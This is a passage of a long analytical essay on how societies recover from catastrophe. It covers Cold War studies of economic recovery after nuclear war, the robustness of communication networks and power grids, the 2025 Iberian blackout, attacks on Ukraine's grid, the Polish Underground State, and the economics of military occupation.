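During the Cold War, American officials wanted to know whether these recoveries indicated what would follow a nuclear attack. Essential Scholars (2023) recounts that Hirshleifer surveyed historical disasters for the U.S. Air Force in 1963 and found no support for the popular idea that survivors would regress to savagery. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of privation but saw no reason in history for pessimism about eventual recovery.

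Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963) set a stricter standard, requiring that a surviving economy be able to support itself permanently. It tentatively estimated how large an attack would make this unlikely without advance preparation. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the U.S. Senate, described the problem as a race. Survivors could live for a while on stored food, fuel and clothing, but they would have to produce enough to cover their needs and replace worn-out equipment before the stocks ran out.

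A simple calculation shows how close such a race could be. Suppose survivors have enough stocks to meet all their needs for 12 months, and production begins at 40% of those needs. If production rises by 3 percentage points a month, it reaches 100% after 20 months, and the survivors use up half their stocks on the way. If it rises by only 1 point a month, they would need 18 months' stocks to reach 100%, so theirs run out after about 25 months, with production at 65% of needs. The Office of Technology Assessment feared that consumption would then have to fall to match production, hungry and poorly equipped workers would produce even less, and the economy might spiral down to the level of the Middle Ages.

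The office expected organization to be the most serious problem after an all-out attack. People might stay home from work to guard against looters, and they might hide supplies so the government couldn't confiscate them. With many owners dead and records destroyed, it might be unclear who had the right to repair a factory. Such an attack would leave far fewer people to sort this out than the bombing of Germany or Japan did. Government studies reviewed by the office estimated that 35 to 77% of Americans would die if they had not evacuated, not counting later deaths from hunger or untreated injuries. Those studies came before the research on nuclear winter. The Cato Institute published an analysis arguing that planners had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to society.

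A nuclear attack could also do in one blow what had taken the Allies months of repeated raids. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office of Technology Assessment imagined ten Soviet missiles, each with ten warheads, attacking American oil refineries. They would destroy 64% of the country's refining capacity and kill about five million people. A similar American attack would destroy 73% of Soviet capacity and kill about one million. According to the report, refineries made good targets because there were few of them and they took a long time to build. Crews at Leuna had the plant partly running again within days, but the office thought it unlikely that anyone could repair any of the American refineries hit in the nuclear attack. Many of the people who knew how to build or run them would be dead.

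Even so, the office expected both countries to survive this limited attack. The Soviet economy's ability to support itself "would not be at issue," though shortages would be severe and agriculture would suffer. Ten missiles could cripple an essential industry without a follow-up raid. They would still leave a large government, most of the people and a third or a quarter of the refineries.

The most important objection to using Germany and Japan as models is that both had help from an undamaged outside world. The Office of Technology Assessment's report includes a fictional account of Charlottesville, Virginia, after a nuclear war, in which one official complains, "Everyone forgets the amount of aid that came in from outside." Davis and Weinstein's study of Japan doesn't answer this objection. They found that government rebuilding money explained very little of the difference between cities,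 but they left out most food aid and industrial subsidies because these did not favor particular places. Such aid could have been vital to the country as a whole.

German industry drew on forced labor, factories and raw materials from much of occupied Europe in 1943 and 1944, though its repairs received no friendly foreign aid. Hamburg likewise had the support of the rest of Germany. Both recoveries relied on a larger area that the bombs had missed or damaged less, much as Iran has relied on its foreign suppliers.

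*Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987) reviewed three decades of Cold War studies and found that most had modeled the American economy without international trade, even though many other countries would probably escape direct damage. Undamaged countries might not give much aid, but they could sell fuel, medicine and spare parts to survivors who had something to trade. In the Charlottesville story, Latin American countries sell refined oil to the United States, and politicians there are under pressure to double the price.

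## Power grids and other networks under attack

Fuel, medicine and spare parts from undamaged countries reach survivors only if ports, railways and power lines still work. Engineers describe such systems as networks of nodes (ports, substations) joined by links (railways, power lines). A network can fail while most of its nodes are intact, because a power station whose lines are down supplies nobody. Researchers usually consider a network collapsed when the largest group of nodes that can still reach one another is a tiny share of the whole.

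### Baran's distributed network

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, looked for a way to keep several hundred military communications stations in contact after a nuclear attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) measured survival by the share of stations that were undamaged and still connected to the largest surviving group. Smaller groups counted as lost because they could not work with the rest.

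In a centralized network, every station depends on one hub. Joining several of these networks helps only a little, since an attacker can still cut communications by destroying a few hubs. Baran proposed a distributed network, shaped like a fishing net, in which each station is linked to several neighbors and no single station is essential.

Baran compared designs by dividing each design's number of links by the smallest number that could connect all its stations. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. With about three times the minimum number of links, the network lost almost nothing beyond the stations destroyed outright, even under very heavy attacks. Past a certain point, though, it deteriorated rapidly, and adding more links helped little.

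An attacker would also need many weapons to cut the network in two. If 32 links cross the middle and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target, it takes 288 weapons, nine per link, to have a better than 90% chance of cutting them all. Almost half the stations could still work together after the split.

These results assumed that stations could send a message by any open route. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, communications suffered much more. He therefore wanted to divide messages into standard blocks that each station would pass on by the best route available, much as the Internet does now. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) added that extra elements bring an exponential gain only if they fail independently, not if a common cause can make them fail together.

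Power grids can't use spare routes so freely. Electricity divides itself among the available lines according to their physical properties, so when one line fails, the others have to carry its load. Suppose a city gets all its power from four identical lines, each carrying 70 units and able to carry 100. If one fails, the other three carry about 93 each and keep working. If an attack cuts two, the remaining two would have to carry 140 each, so they disconnect as well and the city loses all its power.

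### Losing the hubs

Many networks have grown without a plan like Baran's, and some have a few nodes with far more links than the rest. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. In the second, new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs and many nodes with only a few links. Physicists call this pattern scale-free.

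They removed nodes either at random or from most to least connected. As they did so, they measured the size of the largest connected group and the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the paths between the others, because a randomly chosen node usually has few links. Removing the most connected 5% doubled the length of the paths, and the network broke into fragments once about 18% had been removed in this way. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random had no effect on path length, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

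Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how much random loss a randomly connected network can take. Let k be the mean squared number of links per node divided by the mean number. The network breaks up when the share of nodes removed reaches

1 − 1/(k − 1)

Each link leads to a node that has, on average, k − 1 other links. If at least one of those usually leads to a surviving node, the connected group continues. Where there are four such onward links, removing three-quarters of the nodes leaves an average of one, the point at which the group breaks up.

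In a large random network averaging four links per node, the mean square of the number of links is 20, so k is 5 and the network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives the same threshold for random networks. Albert and colleagues had put the breaking point of their random network at 28%. The 75% figure is more reliable because it follows from a mathematical result proved decades earlier.

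Hubs raise k sharply because of the squaring. In a network of a million nodes where 99% have two links and 1% have 202, the average is still four, but k is 103, so the network survives random losses of up to about 99%. Removing just the hubs, 1% of the nodes, would leave only short chains. A random network without large hubs is also easier to break by removing the best-connected nodes first than by removing nodes at random, but by the same reasoning this would take about 36% of its nodes.

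### How the Internet is actually built

The engineers John Doyle, David Alderson, Lun Li and Walter Willinger replied that the real Internet doesn't have hubs of this kind at its center. A router, the machine that directs traffic, can handle many slow connections or a few very fast ones. Companies therefore put routers with a few fast connections in the core and routers with many slow connections near the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices. Destroying one of these edge routers cuts off its customers but leaves the core working.

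The map that Albert and colleagues used had a different weakness as a guide to physical attacks. Each node was a whole network run by a company, university or other organization. Removing a node from the map took one step, but physically disabling that network could mean destroying equipment in dozens of cities.

Later work supports the engineers' main point. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three Internet maps with altered versions of them and found that the number of links per node did not by itself determine how robust a network was. Matisziw, Grubesic and Guo (2012), in *Robustness Elasticity in Complex Networks*, object that most such analyses also ignore how much traffic the nodes exchange. The mathematics of hubs still holds for networks that have them, but an analyst has to know the layout and the traffic before applying it.

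Doyle and colleagues thought the Internet was fragile mainly because of the rules its machines share. Routers generally accept their neighbors' announcements about which routes are open. A false announcement can therefore misdirect traffic across many countries without damaging any equipment.

### Protection against expected failures

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson had already offered a general explanation for systems that are "robust yet fragile," meaning that they withstand the failures they were built for but fail badly under others. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008), which looks for this pattern in models of dividing cells, summarizes the idea as resistance to some disturbances combined with high sensitivity to others. Carlson and Doyle argue that good design itself produces the fragility, because designers have limited resources and use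 them to guard against the failures they expect.

Suppose a power company has $10 million to divide between protection against storms, which cause 99% of its emergencies, and protection against an unfamiliar fault, which causes the other 1%. Assume also that the loss from either, in millions of dollars, is 100 divided by the number of millions spent on preventing it.

| Spending | Loss in a storm | Loss from the unfamiliar fault | Average loss per emergency |
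|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million on each | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $9.1 million on storms, $0.9 million on the fault | $11 million | $110 million | $12 million |

The second plan minimizes the company's average loss, cutting it by 40%, but makes the loss from the rare failure more than five times as large. An enemy can deliberately cause that kind of failure.

Adding protective equipment doesn't always make a network less vulnerable. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, points out that new components can create vulnerabilities of their own. A backup generator, for example, needs a switch to connect it, and the switch can fail.

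### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communications network to control it, and that network needs electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), modeled two networks in which each node depends on a partner in the other. When some nodes in the first network fail at random, their partners in the second fail too, which cuts other nodes off from the second network's largest connected group. Those nodes then fail, along with their partners in the first network, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

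For very large random networks averaging four links, the model gives these results:

| Nodes removed at random from the first network | Share of all nodes in the largest working group, if it stands alone | Share if it depends on a second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 25% | 71% | 64% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | near 0 |
| 70% | 9% | near 0 |
| 75% | near 0 | near 0 |

The network on its own shrinks gradually as it nears its breaking point. The dependent network still has almost a third of its nodes working just before the share removed reaches about 39%, and then it collapses completely. An operator who watched only the number of working nodes might get little warning.

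Hubs protect a single network against random failure, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. In an example from *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), the later of two papers with that title, one failed power station leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

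The model's weakest assumption is that a node stops as soon as its partner does. Real systems often have backups. Telephone exchanges have batteries, and workers can operate many substations by hand. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) modeled nodes with several suppliers.

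In December 2015, hackers took over control systems at three regional power companies in Ukraine. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) puts the number of customers who lost power at about 225,000. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within hours. The outage would have lasted longer if the grid could run only by computer. Backup supplies run down, though, so a failure that a city could tolerate for an evening may spread to its phones and water pumps after several days.

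### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel that investigated for almost a year. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause and described the event as Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage.

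Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up. Operators hold it down by using power plants and large coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Before the collapse, Spanish and French operators had calmed unusual swings on the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants were not set up to respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spanish operators switched the reactors by hand. They had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected at 12:32 and ran out of time to add the rest.

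The failure then spread from plant to plant. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57, followed within 20 seconds by two more groups producing 727 and 928 megawatts. Together they had supplied about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand reported by Digital Substation. Plants that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and automatic protection shut down more plants. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

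Both countries had an emergency system that automatically cut off some customers. This is a sensible defense against a power shortage, because it helps the remaining plants meet demand. On April 28 the system worked but could not stop the collapse, because cutting demand does not lower a voltage that is already too high and can raise it further. The devices that disconnected the plants also protected the machines but harmed the grid. Carlson and Doyle's theory describes this kind of failure well, though the panel also found plain errors, such as protection settings that did not meet the requirements.

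Dispersal gave little protection, because many small generators, including solar panels on thousands of separate roofs, responded to the rising voltage in the same way and disconnected. The failure was better contained at the borders. A small area of southwestern France lost power briefly, but the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance.

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power plants need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with plants that don't, often hydroelectric ones, and use each to power a small "island" of the grid. They then connect the islands and add more plants and customers. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 p.m., although some of the first attempts had failed. Supplies from France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* by ACER, the European Union's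 agency for energy regulators. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m., about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia's attacks on Ukraine have lasted longer and done far more damage to equipment. In the first campaign, which began in October 2022, Russia concentrated on the high-voltage substations that carry power around the country. From spring 2024 it also struck power plants heavily. Global Rift cites a United Nations finding that the attacks between March and August 2024 destroyed about 9 gigawatts of capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter.

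The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025) follows the capacity that operators could turn on when they needed it. (One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

| Time | Available capacity, in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | about 38 |
| After the first year | about 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | about 15 |
| Expected for the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 |

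Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its generating capacity by mid-2024, partly through Russian occupation, but its grid did not collapse permanently. The country had started the war with much more capacity than the 18 gigawatts it needed at peak demand in the winter of 2023–24. Operators also cut power to different districts in turn to keep demand within supply. Some cities went without power for 12 hours or more a day.

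Ukraine was able to restore much of its electricity supply when it had a few months to make repairs. Between June and September 2025, it exported more electricity than it imported. Then the attacks intensified. In September, drones severely damaged the Trypilska power plant, which workers had recently rebuilt after its destruction in 2024. Wang Nengquan (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that by January 2026 Ukraine could generate only about 11 gigawatts against a demand of 18. If 4 gigawatts went to hospitals, water pumps and other services that had to stay on, the remaining 7 would have supplied everyone else for about half the day.

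Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022, which gave it a source of power that Russia was not bombing. By the winter of 2025–26 it could count on importing 2.1 gigawatts, about 12% of its peak demand of 18 gigawatts. Congested lines on both sides of the border kept it from importing more. Imports arrive in the west, but the worst shortages are often in the east, near the front. Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych (2025), in *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine*, warned that damaged lines and transformers might keep power from reaching where it was needed, and that official secrecy made outside estimates uncertain.

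Transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for local lines, are especially hard to replace. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order. Wang writes that Ukrainian crews often used mobile transformers and temporary repairs to get damaged substations working again. According to Wang's summary, the agency's advice for the winter of 2026–27 includes stockpiling equipment.

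Many small power sources would give an attacker more targets and make each one less important. In September 2025, DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, opened batteries at six sites. Together they can supply 600,000 homes for two hours. They deliver up to 200 megawatts, about 1% of peak winter demand, so they help in brief emergencies but can't replace a large plant. A study announced in the International Energy Agency's *New IEA report outlines key steps to build more resilient and decentralised power system in Ukraine* suggests a much larger expansion, adding 24 gigawatts of solar power, 11 of wind and 6 of storage by 2030.

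Small plants can still share a weakness. Solar panels produce little on winter evenings, and gas engines all depend on the gas supply. In October 2025, Russian attacks on gas fields stopped almost 60% of Ukraine's gas production, so a town with its own gas engine might have had no fuel to run it. Three nuclear power plants in the west and center still provide about half the country's generating capacity, and their reactors need electricity for cooling even when shut down.

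Ukraine's fifth winter of attacks on its power grid has begun badly. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported on September 1 that Ukraine had completed only 47% of its winter resilience plans. On October 13, a Russian attack significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, advised households and businesses to get their own power sources. In November, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) described repeated strikes that damaged equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Many damaged power plants will stay shut until at least next summer, according to *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (EconoTimes, 2026).

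### Losing power and losing the means to restore it

Spain and Portugal lost all their power but kept nearly all the equipment they needed to restore it. Ukraine has never been without power everywhere for long, but it has lost plants and transformers that will take years to replace. Counting the homes without power on the first afternoon of the Iberian blackout would have made it look worse than the damage in Ukraine. Tejedor, Longjas and colleagues (2017), in *Network robustness assessed within a dual connectivity framework*, similarly object that the usual measures of robustness count only the nodes that still work, when the connections among damaged nodes also affect recovery.

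A stock of spare parts can keep an outage short. Suppose a grid has 100 large transformers in use and 20 spares, and factories can deliver one more each month. If an attack destroys 20, crews can replace them all as soon as they can move and install the spares. If it destroys 60, the grid is still 40 short after crews install the spares, and the last replacement arrives more than three years later. If the attacker instead destroys five a month, the losses also reach 60 after a year, but by then the defender has installed the 20 spares and 12 new transformers, leaving the grid 28 short.

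A sudden attack does more harm than a prolonged campaign that destroys the same number of transformers, because the defender has had no time to order replacements. But repair crews can work undisturbed afterward, so a sudden attack would do lasting harm only if most of the damage was to equipment that people can't quickly repair, replace or do without.

To prevent repairs, a single attack would also have to reach the spares and the factories that make new equipment, many of which may be in other countries. If an attack disabled the grids of many countries at once, those countries would all need the same few kinds of equipment, and the factories that make it might have no power.

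## The Polish Underground State and other defeated countries

Ukraine's repair crews work for a government that still controls most of the country. An occupier can decide which power stations run and arrest anyone who organizes against it. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in five weeks in 1939 and divided it between them. Poland still had a president, a government, a secret army and secret courts for the rest of the war.

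### A government abroad and a state in hiding

Under the 1935 constitution, a Polish president could name his own successor in wartime. Romania interned President Ignacy Mościcki after he crossed the border, so he named Władysław Raczkiewicz, who was in Paris, to succeed him. Raczkiewicz took office on September 30, 1939, and appointed a government under General Władysław Sikorski. *The Polish Underground State, 1939* (2020), an outline by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, notes that Poland never capitulated and that other countries recognized the government in exile. It worked from France until June 1940 and then from London. The lists of successors for a nuclear war serve the same purpose, but Poland's new president was already out of the enemy's reach when he took office.

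On September 27, the day before Warsaw surrendered, a Polish general began building the secret organization that became the Home Army. An official called the Government Delegate ran the civilian side. Studium's *The Polish Underground State and The Home Army (1939-45)*, by the historian Marek Ney-Krwawicz, counts 18 departments under the Delegate, matching the ministries of the exiled government in London. The departments organized secret schools and courses at four underground universities. About 1,500 underground newspapers and other titles appeared during the war. The main political parties, except the communists, formed a secret parliament.

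The exile government had special courts in occupied Poland that could sentence an informer to death and have the Home Army carry out the sentence, but they could hardly settle who owned a house while German officials held the land records. The occupiers also controlled rations and jobs. About six million Polish citizens, half of them Jews, died in the war, most at German hands. Żegota, the underground's council for helping Jews, could save only a small fraction of those in danger.

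### From 40,000 soldiers to 380,000

IPN's *From the Union of Armed Struggle to the Home Army* (2025) puts the secret army at 40,000 soldiers in September 1940 and about 380,000 in spring 1944. These figures are uncertain. *Heavy context dependence* (2015), a study of decisions that underground soldiers faced, gives about 200,000 for 1943, and in July 1944 the Polish staff in London counted only 159,000 officers and men. Most members kept their ordinary jobs, and few had weapons.

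The Germans arrested the Home Army's commander, Stefan Rowecki, in 1943, and Tadeusz Komorowski replaced him. When Komorowski became a German prisoner in 1944, Leopold Okulicki took over. Four men served in turn as Government Delegate. To limit the damage from arrests, members knew as few of their colleagues as possible. If each prisoner leads the police to an average of 0.5 other members, one arrest puts an average of two people in prison, including the first. If each leads them to 0.9, the total is ten, and if the number is one or more, the arrests can continue until the whole network is gone.

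The same organization failed in the part of Poland that the Soviet Union occupied in 1939. Soviet guards caught the general who was supposed to command there as he crossed the border, and the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, arrested so many others that a regional command barely formed. The population and the plan were much the same as in the German zone, so the failure was probably due largely to the occupier's methods. But the underground also had less than two years to establish itself there before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

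### Couriers, radios and secrets

The government in exile sent orders by radio, and the Home Army got its name from a cable that reached Warsaw on February 14, 1942. Radio operators had to keep moving because German direction finders could locate their transmitters. Couriers carried longer reports across Europe on microfilm. From 1941, British aircraft also dropped specially trained Polish soldiers by parachute. According to Poland in Exile's *Cichociemni & The Role of Couriers*, these soldiers made the Home Army more effective. IPN's *Cichociemni Wywalcz wolnosc lub zgin* counts 316 of them and 28 political couriers, an average of only about seven people a month.

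In return, the underground supplied more than 40% of what British intelligence learned from German-occupied areas, according to IPN. That figure measures the amount of information rather than its value, but some of it was extremely valuable. Agents helped locate where Germany produced its V-1 flying bombs. History Hit's *How Poland Proved Vital to the Allied War Effort* describes how they also recovered parts of a V-2 rocket, which an Allied plane collected from occupied Poland. The exile government also circulated reports of mass killings, but this did little to stop them.

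Polish mathematicians had worked out how to read messages from Enigma, the German military's cipher machine, and in July 1939, before the invasion, Polish intelligence explained the method to the British and French. RUSI's *Poland’s Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK’s SIGINT Operations* says that the machine Alan Turing later designed was original but drew inspiration from a Polish one. The Polish codebreakers escaped to France and kept working in secret after France's defeat. The historian Jacek Tebinka told Pochroń, an interviewer for the Polish History Museum, that the Germans arrested some of them in 1942 but never learned from them that the Allies were reading Enigma. Sharing the method ensured that it would survive Poland's defeat, but it also increased the number of people who knew it and might be captured.

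### The Warsaw Rising

The Home Army's main purpose was to launch a general uprising once German power collapsed. In 1943, Germany announced that it had found the graves at Katyn of Polish officers whom Soviet police had shot, and Moscow broke off relations with the exile government. This made the uprising much harder to carry out. The Home Army then adopted a plan called Tempest, in which its units would attack the retreating Germans, come out of hiding with the underground's officials, and act as hosts to the arriving Soviet army.

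This meant giving up concealment just as a second occupier arrived. Home Army units helped the Soviets take Wilno and Lwów, but Soviet police then disarmed such units, arrested their officers and sent the other soldiers to Polish forces under Soviet command. According to *Heavy context dependence*, the security forces arrested about 30,000 Home Army soldiers between July and December 1944.

On August 1, 1944, the Home Army rose up to free Warsaw before the Soviets entered. It hoped to hold the city for a few days but fought for 63 days. The Soviet army halted across the river, and for weeks Stalin refused to let Allied supply planes land on Soviet airfields. British military chiefs had already concluded they could not save a Polish uprising, but the British agency dealing with the Home Army had not made this clear enough. Historians commonly estimate about 16,000 Polish fighters and 150,000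 to 200,000 civilians died. The Germans drove out the surviving residents and demolished much of what was left of the city.

The underground never recovered its former strength. Okulicki dissolved the Home Army in January 1945, and in March the NKVD arrested him, the Government Delegate and other leaders, who had come for what they thought were negotiations. The Soviet government put them on trial. In July, Britain and the United States recognized a new communist-dominated government, and the civilian underground dissolved itself. Some partisans fought on, but only a small number remained after an amnesty in 1947.

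The Polish state had survived as an organization but had not freed the country. Many Poles blame the Allied leaders who met at Yalta in February 1945. Tebinka considers this a great simplification, because only armed force could have kept the Soviet Union from dominating Poland. Churchill considered using force that spring, but there was no political will for another war. Tebinka's argument is persuasive, since the Soviet army already held the country. If the Home Army had stayed hidden, many of its soldiers and most of those killed in Warsaw might have lived, but Soviet troops would still have been in Poland.

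### What the exile government kept until 1990

After July 1945, the exile government no longer controlled an army or had most of its embassies, though a few countries still recognized it, the last until 1972. It kept its constitution, its insignia and an unbroken line of presidents. But the rule that had saved the presidency in 1939 gave the president great power over who succeeded him. In 1954 President August Zaleski refused to leave when his seven-year term ended, and opponents set up a rival body that claimed his powers until 1972.

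On December 22, 1990, the last president in exile, Ryszard Kaczorowski, handed the insignia to Lech Wałęsa, whom Poles had just elected. Wałęsa could therefore take office as heir to the prewar republic instead of the communist state. This mattered to many Poles, but the exile government had done little to end communist rule. The Solidarity movement, a failing economy and Moscow's unwillingness to send troops were much more important.

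### Ships, colonies and legations

Other defeated countries also had people or property that the victor could not seize. The table shows what these were and whether the leaders told their people to stop fighting.

| Country | Beyond the victor's reach | Did the leaders order people to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1939 | government, codebreakers, some soldiers and ships | no |
| Norway, 1940 | king, government, gold, about 1,000 merchant ships | forces in Norway surrendered, but the king and government fought on |
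| France, 1940 | most of the colonies, a few thousand soldiers in Britain | Pétain's government did, de Gaulle urged people to fight on |
| Baltic states, 1940 | legations and gold abroad | governments accepted the Soviet troops, but partisans fought later |
| Iraq, 2003 | hidden weapons, fighters who could cross the borders | no |
| Germany, 1945 | submarines at sea, garrisons abroad | yes |
| Japan, 1945 | armies overseas | yes |

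Norway was the country best able to pay for its own government in exile. Most of its merchant fleet was at sea or in foreign ports when Germany invaded, and the government requisitioned the ships for the Allied war effort. They earned enough to support the government in London, though nearly half the fleet sank during the war. Resistance groups at home could get help from Britain and escape to neutral Sweden, but they did not drive the Germans out. About 350,000 German troops were still in Norway in May 1945, when they surrendered because Germany had lost the war elsewhere. Soviet troops had entered the far north in October 1944, as they had entered Poland, but they left within a year. Norway regained its independence partly because Stalin did not try to keep the country.

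General Charles de Gaulle's Free French had only a few thousand soldiers in the summer of 1940, until Chad and most of France's other colonies in central Africa joined him. These colonies gave him territory to govern, taxes and recruits. Most of the empire, including North Africa, was also beyond Germany's reach but still obeyed the defeated government in Vichy. Much of it changed sides only after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. By 1944 a French army of more than 200,000, raised largely in Africa, was fighting its way through southern France.

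The Baltic states had much less. Their governments accepted Soviet troops in June 1940 without a fight, and the Soviet Union annexed all three countries that summer. When Soviet forces returned in 1944 after the German occupation, tens of thousands of partisans fought them from the forests, with almost no help from abroad. In March 1949, Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people, many of them farm families who might have fed the partisans. Organized fighting had ended by the mid-1950s.

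The Baltic legations in Washington and London lasted until the states regained independence in 1990 and 1991. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) says that President Roosevelt was willing to delay an alliance with Moscow over the question. When the Soviet Union weakened, the Baltic governments could say they were restoring states that still existed in law, which made it easier for other countries to recognize them. But the diplomats had no military forces and could not have ended the occupation themselves.

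### When leaders order a surrender

Germany and Japan still had forces that the Allies had not defeated, but nearly all obeyed orders to surrender. Karl Dönitz, Hitler's chosen successor, ordered submarines at sea to give themselves up and told the Nazi guerrilla organization, Werewolf, to stop its attacks. Two submarines sailed to Argentina instead. In Japan, officers tried and failed to seize the recording of the emperor's surrender speech before its broadcast on August 15, 1945. Millions of soldiers then laid down their arms, many on islands or in parts of China the Allies had never retaken. One lieutenant, Hiroo Onoda, hid in the Philippines until 1974 and gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

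The orders were only part of the reason for the calm. Edelstein (2004) argues in *Occupational Hazards* that people accept an occupation more readily if they need help to rebuild, fear the same outside enemy as the occupier, and believe the occupier will leave. The Germans and Japanese were exhausted by war, and many feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the Americans. The United States also kept the emperor as a symbolic leader, which reduced opposition in Japan.

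Baghdad fell within three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but nobody with authority over the country surrendered. In May the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay or commanders who could have told them to cooperate. Saddam Hussein called for resistance from hiding, and the insurgency continued after American soldiers captured him in December. Fighters came in through Syria, and Iran armed some of the militias. Nearly 4,500 American service members had died by the time the troops left in 2011. The insurgents made the occupation very expensive, but they didn't restore the government that had lost the war.

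The number of occupying soldiers doesn't explain the difference. The United States began with about 450,000 troops for some 72 million people in Japan, and it had about 150,000 for 25 million in Iraq. Both come to roughly six soldiers per 1,000 people. (At that rate, occupying a world of eight billion would take about 50 million soldiers, even if people resisted as little as the Japanese did.)

### Does conquest pay?

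France under German occupation is strong evidence that occupying a modern country can bring in more than it costs, although Iraq fits the common view that it never does. Germany charged the Vichy government 400 million francs a day, far more than its occupation troops cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) calculates that French payments rose from about 20% of the country's output in 1940 to 37% in both 1941 and 1942 and 55% in 1943. These shares are somewhat too high because the output figures leave out much of the black market. Even so, the payments over the whole occupation exceeded a year of prewar output.

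Germany also set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for its soldiers and buyers. By one estimate, its revenue from all the countries it occupied equaled 40% of its own tax revenue. France supplied 42% of this occupation revenue, an amount equal to about 17% of Germany's own tax revenue. Collecting the money cost Germany little because French officials did most of the work. They raised it through taxes, loans and newly created money, hoping cooperation would spare France something worse.

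*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) concludes from this and other occupations, including the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, that an invader who is ruthless enough can repress opposition and force an industrial society to work for it. Modern industry may even make this easier, since a factory owner needs fuel, rail transport and permits that the occupier can withhold.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that Liberman studied only places where the invader had gained enough control to start exploiting them. A people that fights hard against invasion may also be hard to exploit afterward, so France might be a poor guide to what would have happened in Britain. Brooks also doubts that the Soviet empire was profitable. One study put its cost at up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two thirds of the money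 going to Eastern Europe. Liberman's accounts also leave out the cost of winning the war.

According to Brooks, conquest has become less profitable in the richest economies because companies spread production over many countries and depend more on knowledge. An invader who seizes a factory may get only one stage of a process whose other stages are abroad. The economic logic is plausible, but Brooks did not test it on an actual occupation. Dependence on foreign suppliers could also make it harder for the occupied country to recover.

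Edelstein's results look worse for occupiers than Liberman's. Of 24 completed occupations since 1815, he judges seven to be successes, four mixed and 13 failures. Six of the successes began around the end of the Second World War. But he studied only occupations meant to be temporary, and asked whether they protected the occupier's interests for long enough to justify the cost. His sample excludes German-occupied France and Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe. An occupier can therefore take a great deal of money and steel from a country for several years and still fail to leave a friendly government behind.

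### When resistance can matter

Fazal finds that about half the states that died violently since 1816 later revived. Revival was more likely where people resisted for nationalist reasons. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, Iraq died in 2003 even though its borders stayed the same.

The finding gives hope to an occupied people but may do little to deter an invader. Kuwait regained its independence in seven months because an American-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army in 1991. The Baltic states took about 50 years to regain theirs, and Poland took 123 after its neighbors divided it up in 1795. Resistance may also be more common where a state had a good chance of returning anyway.

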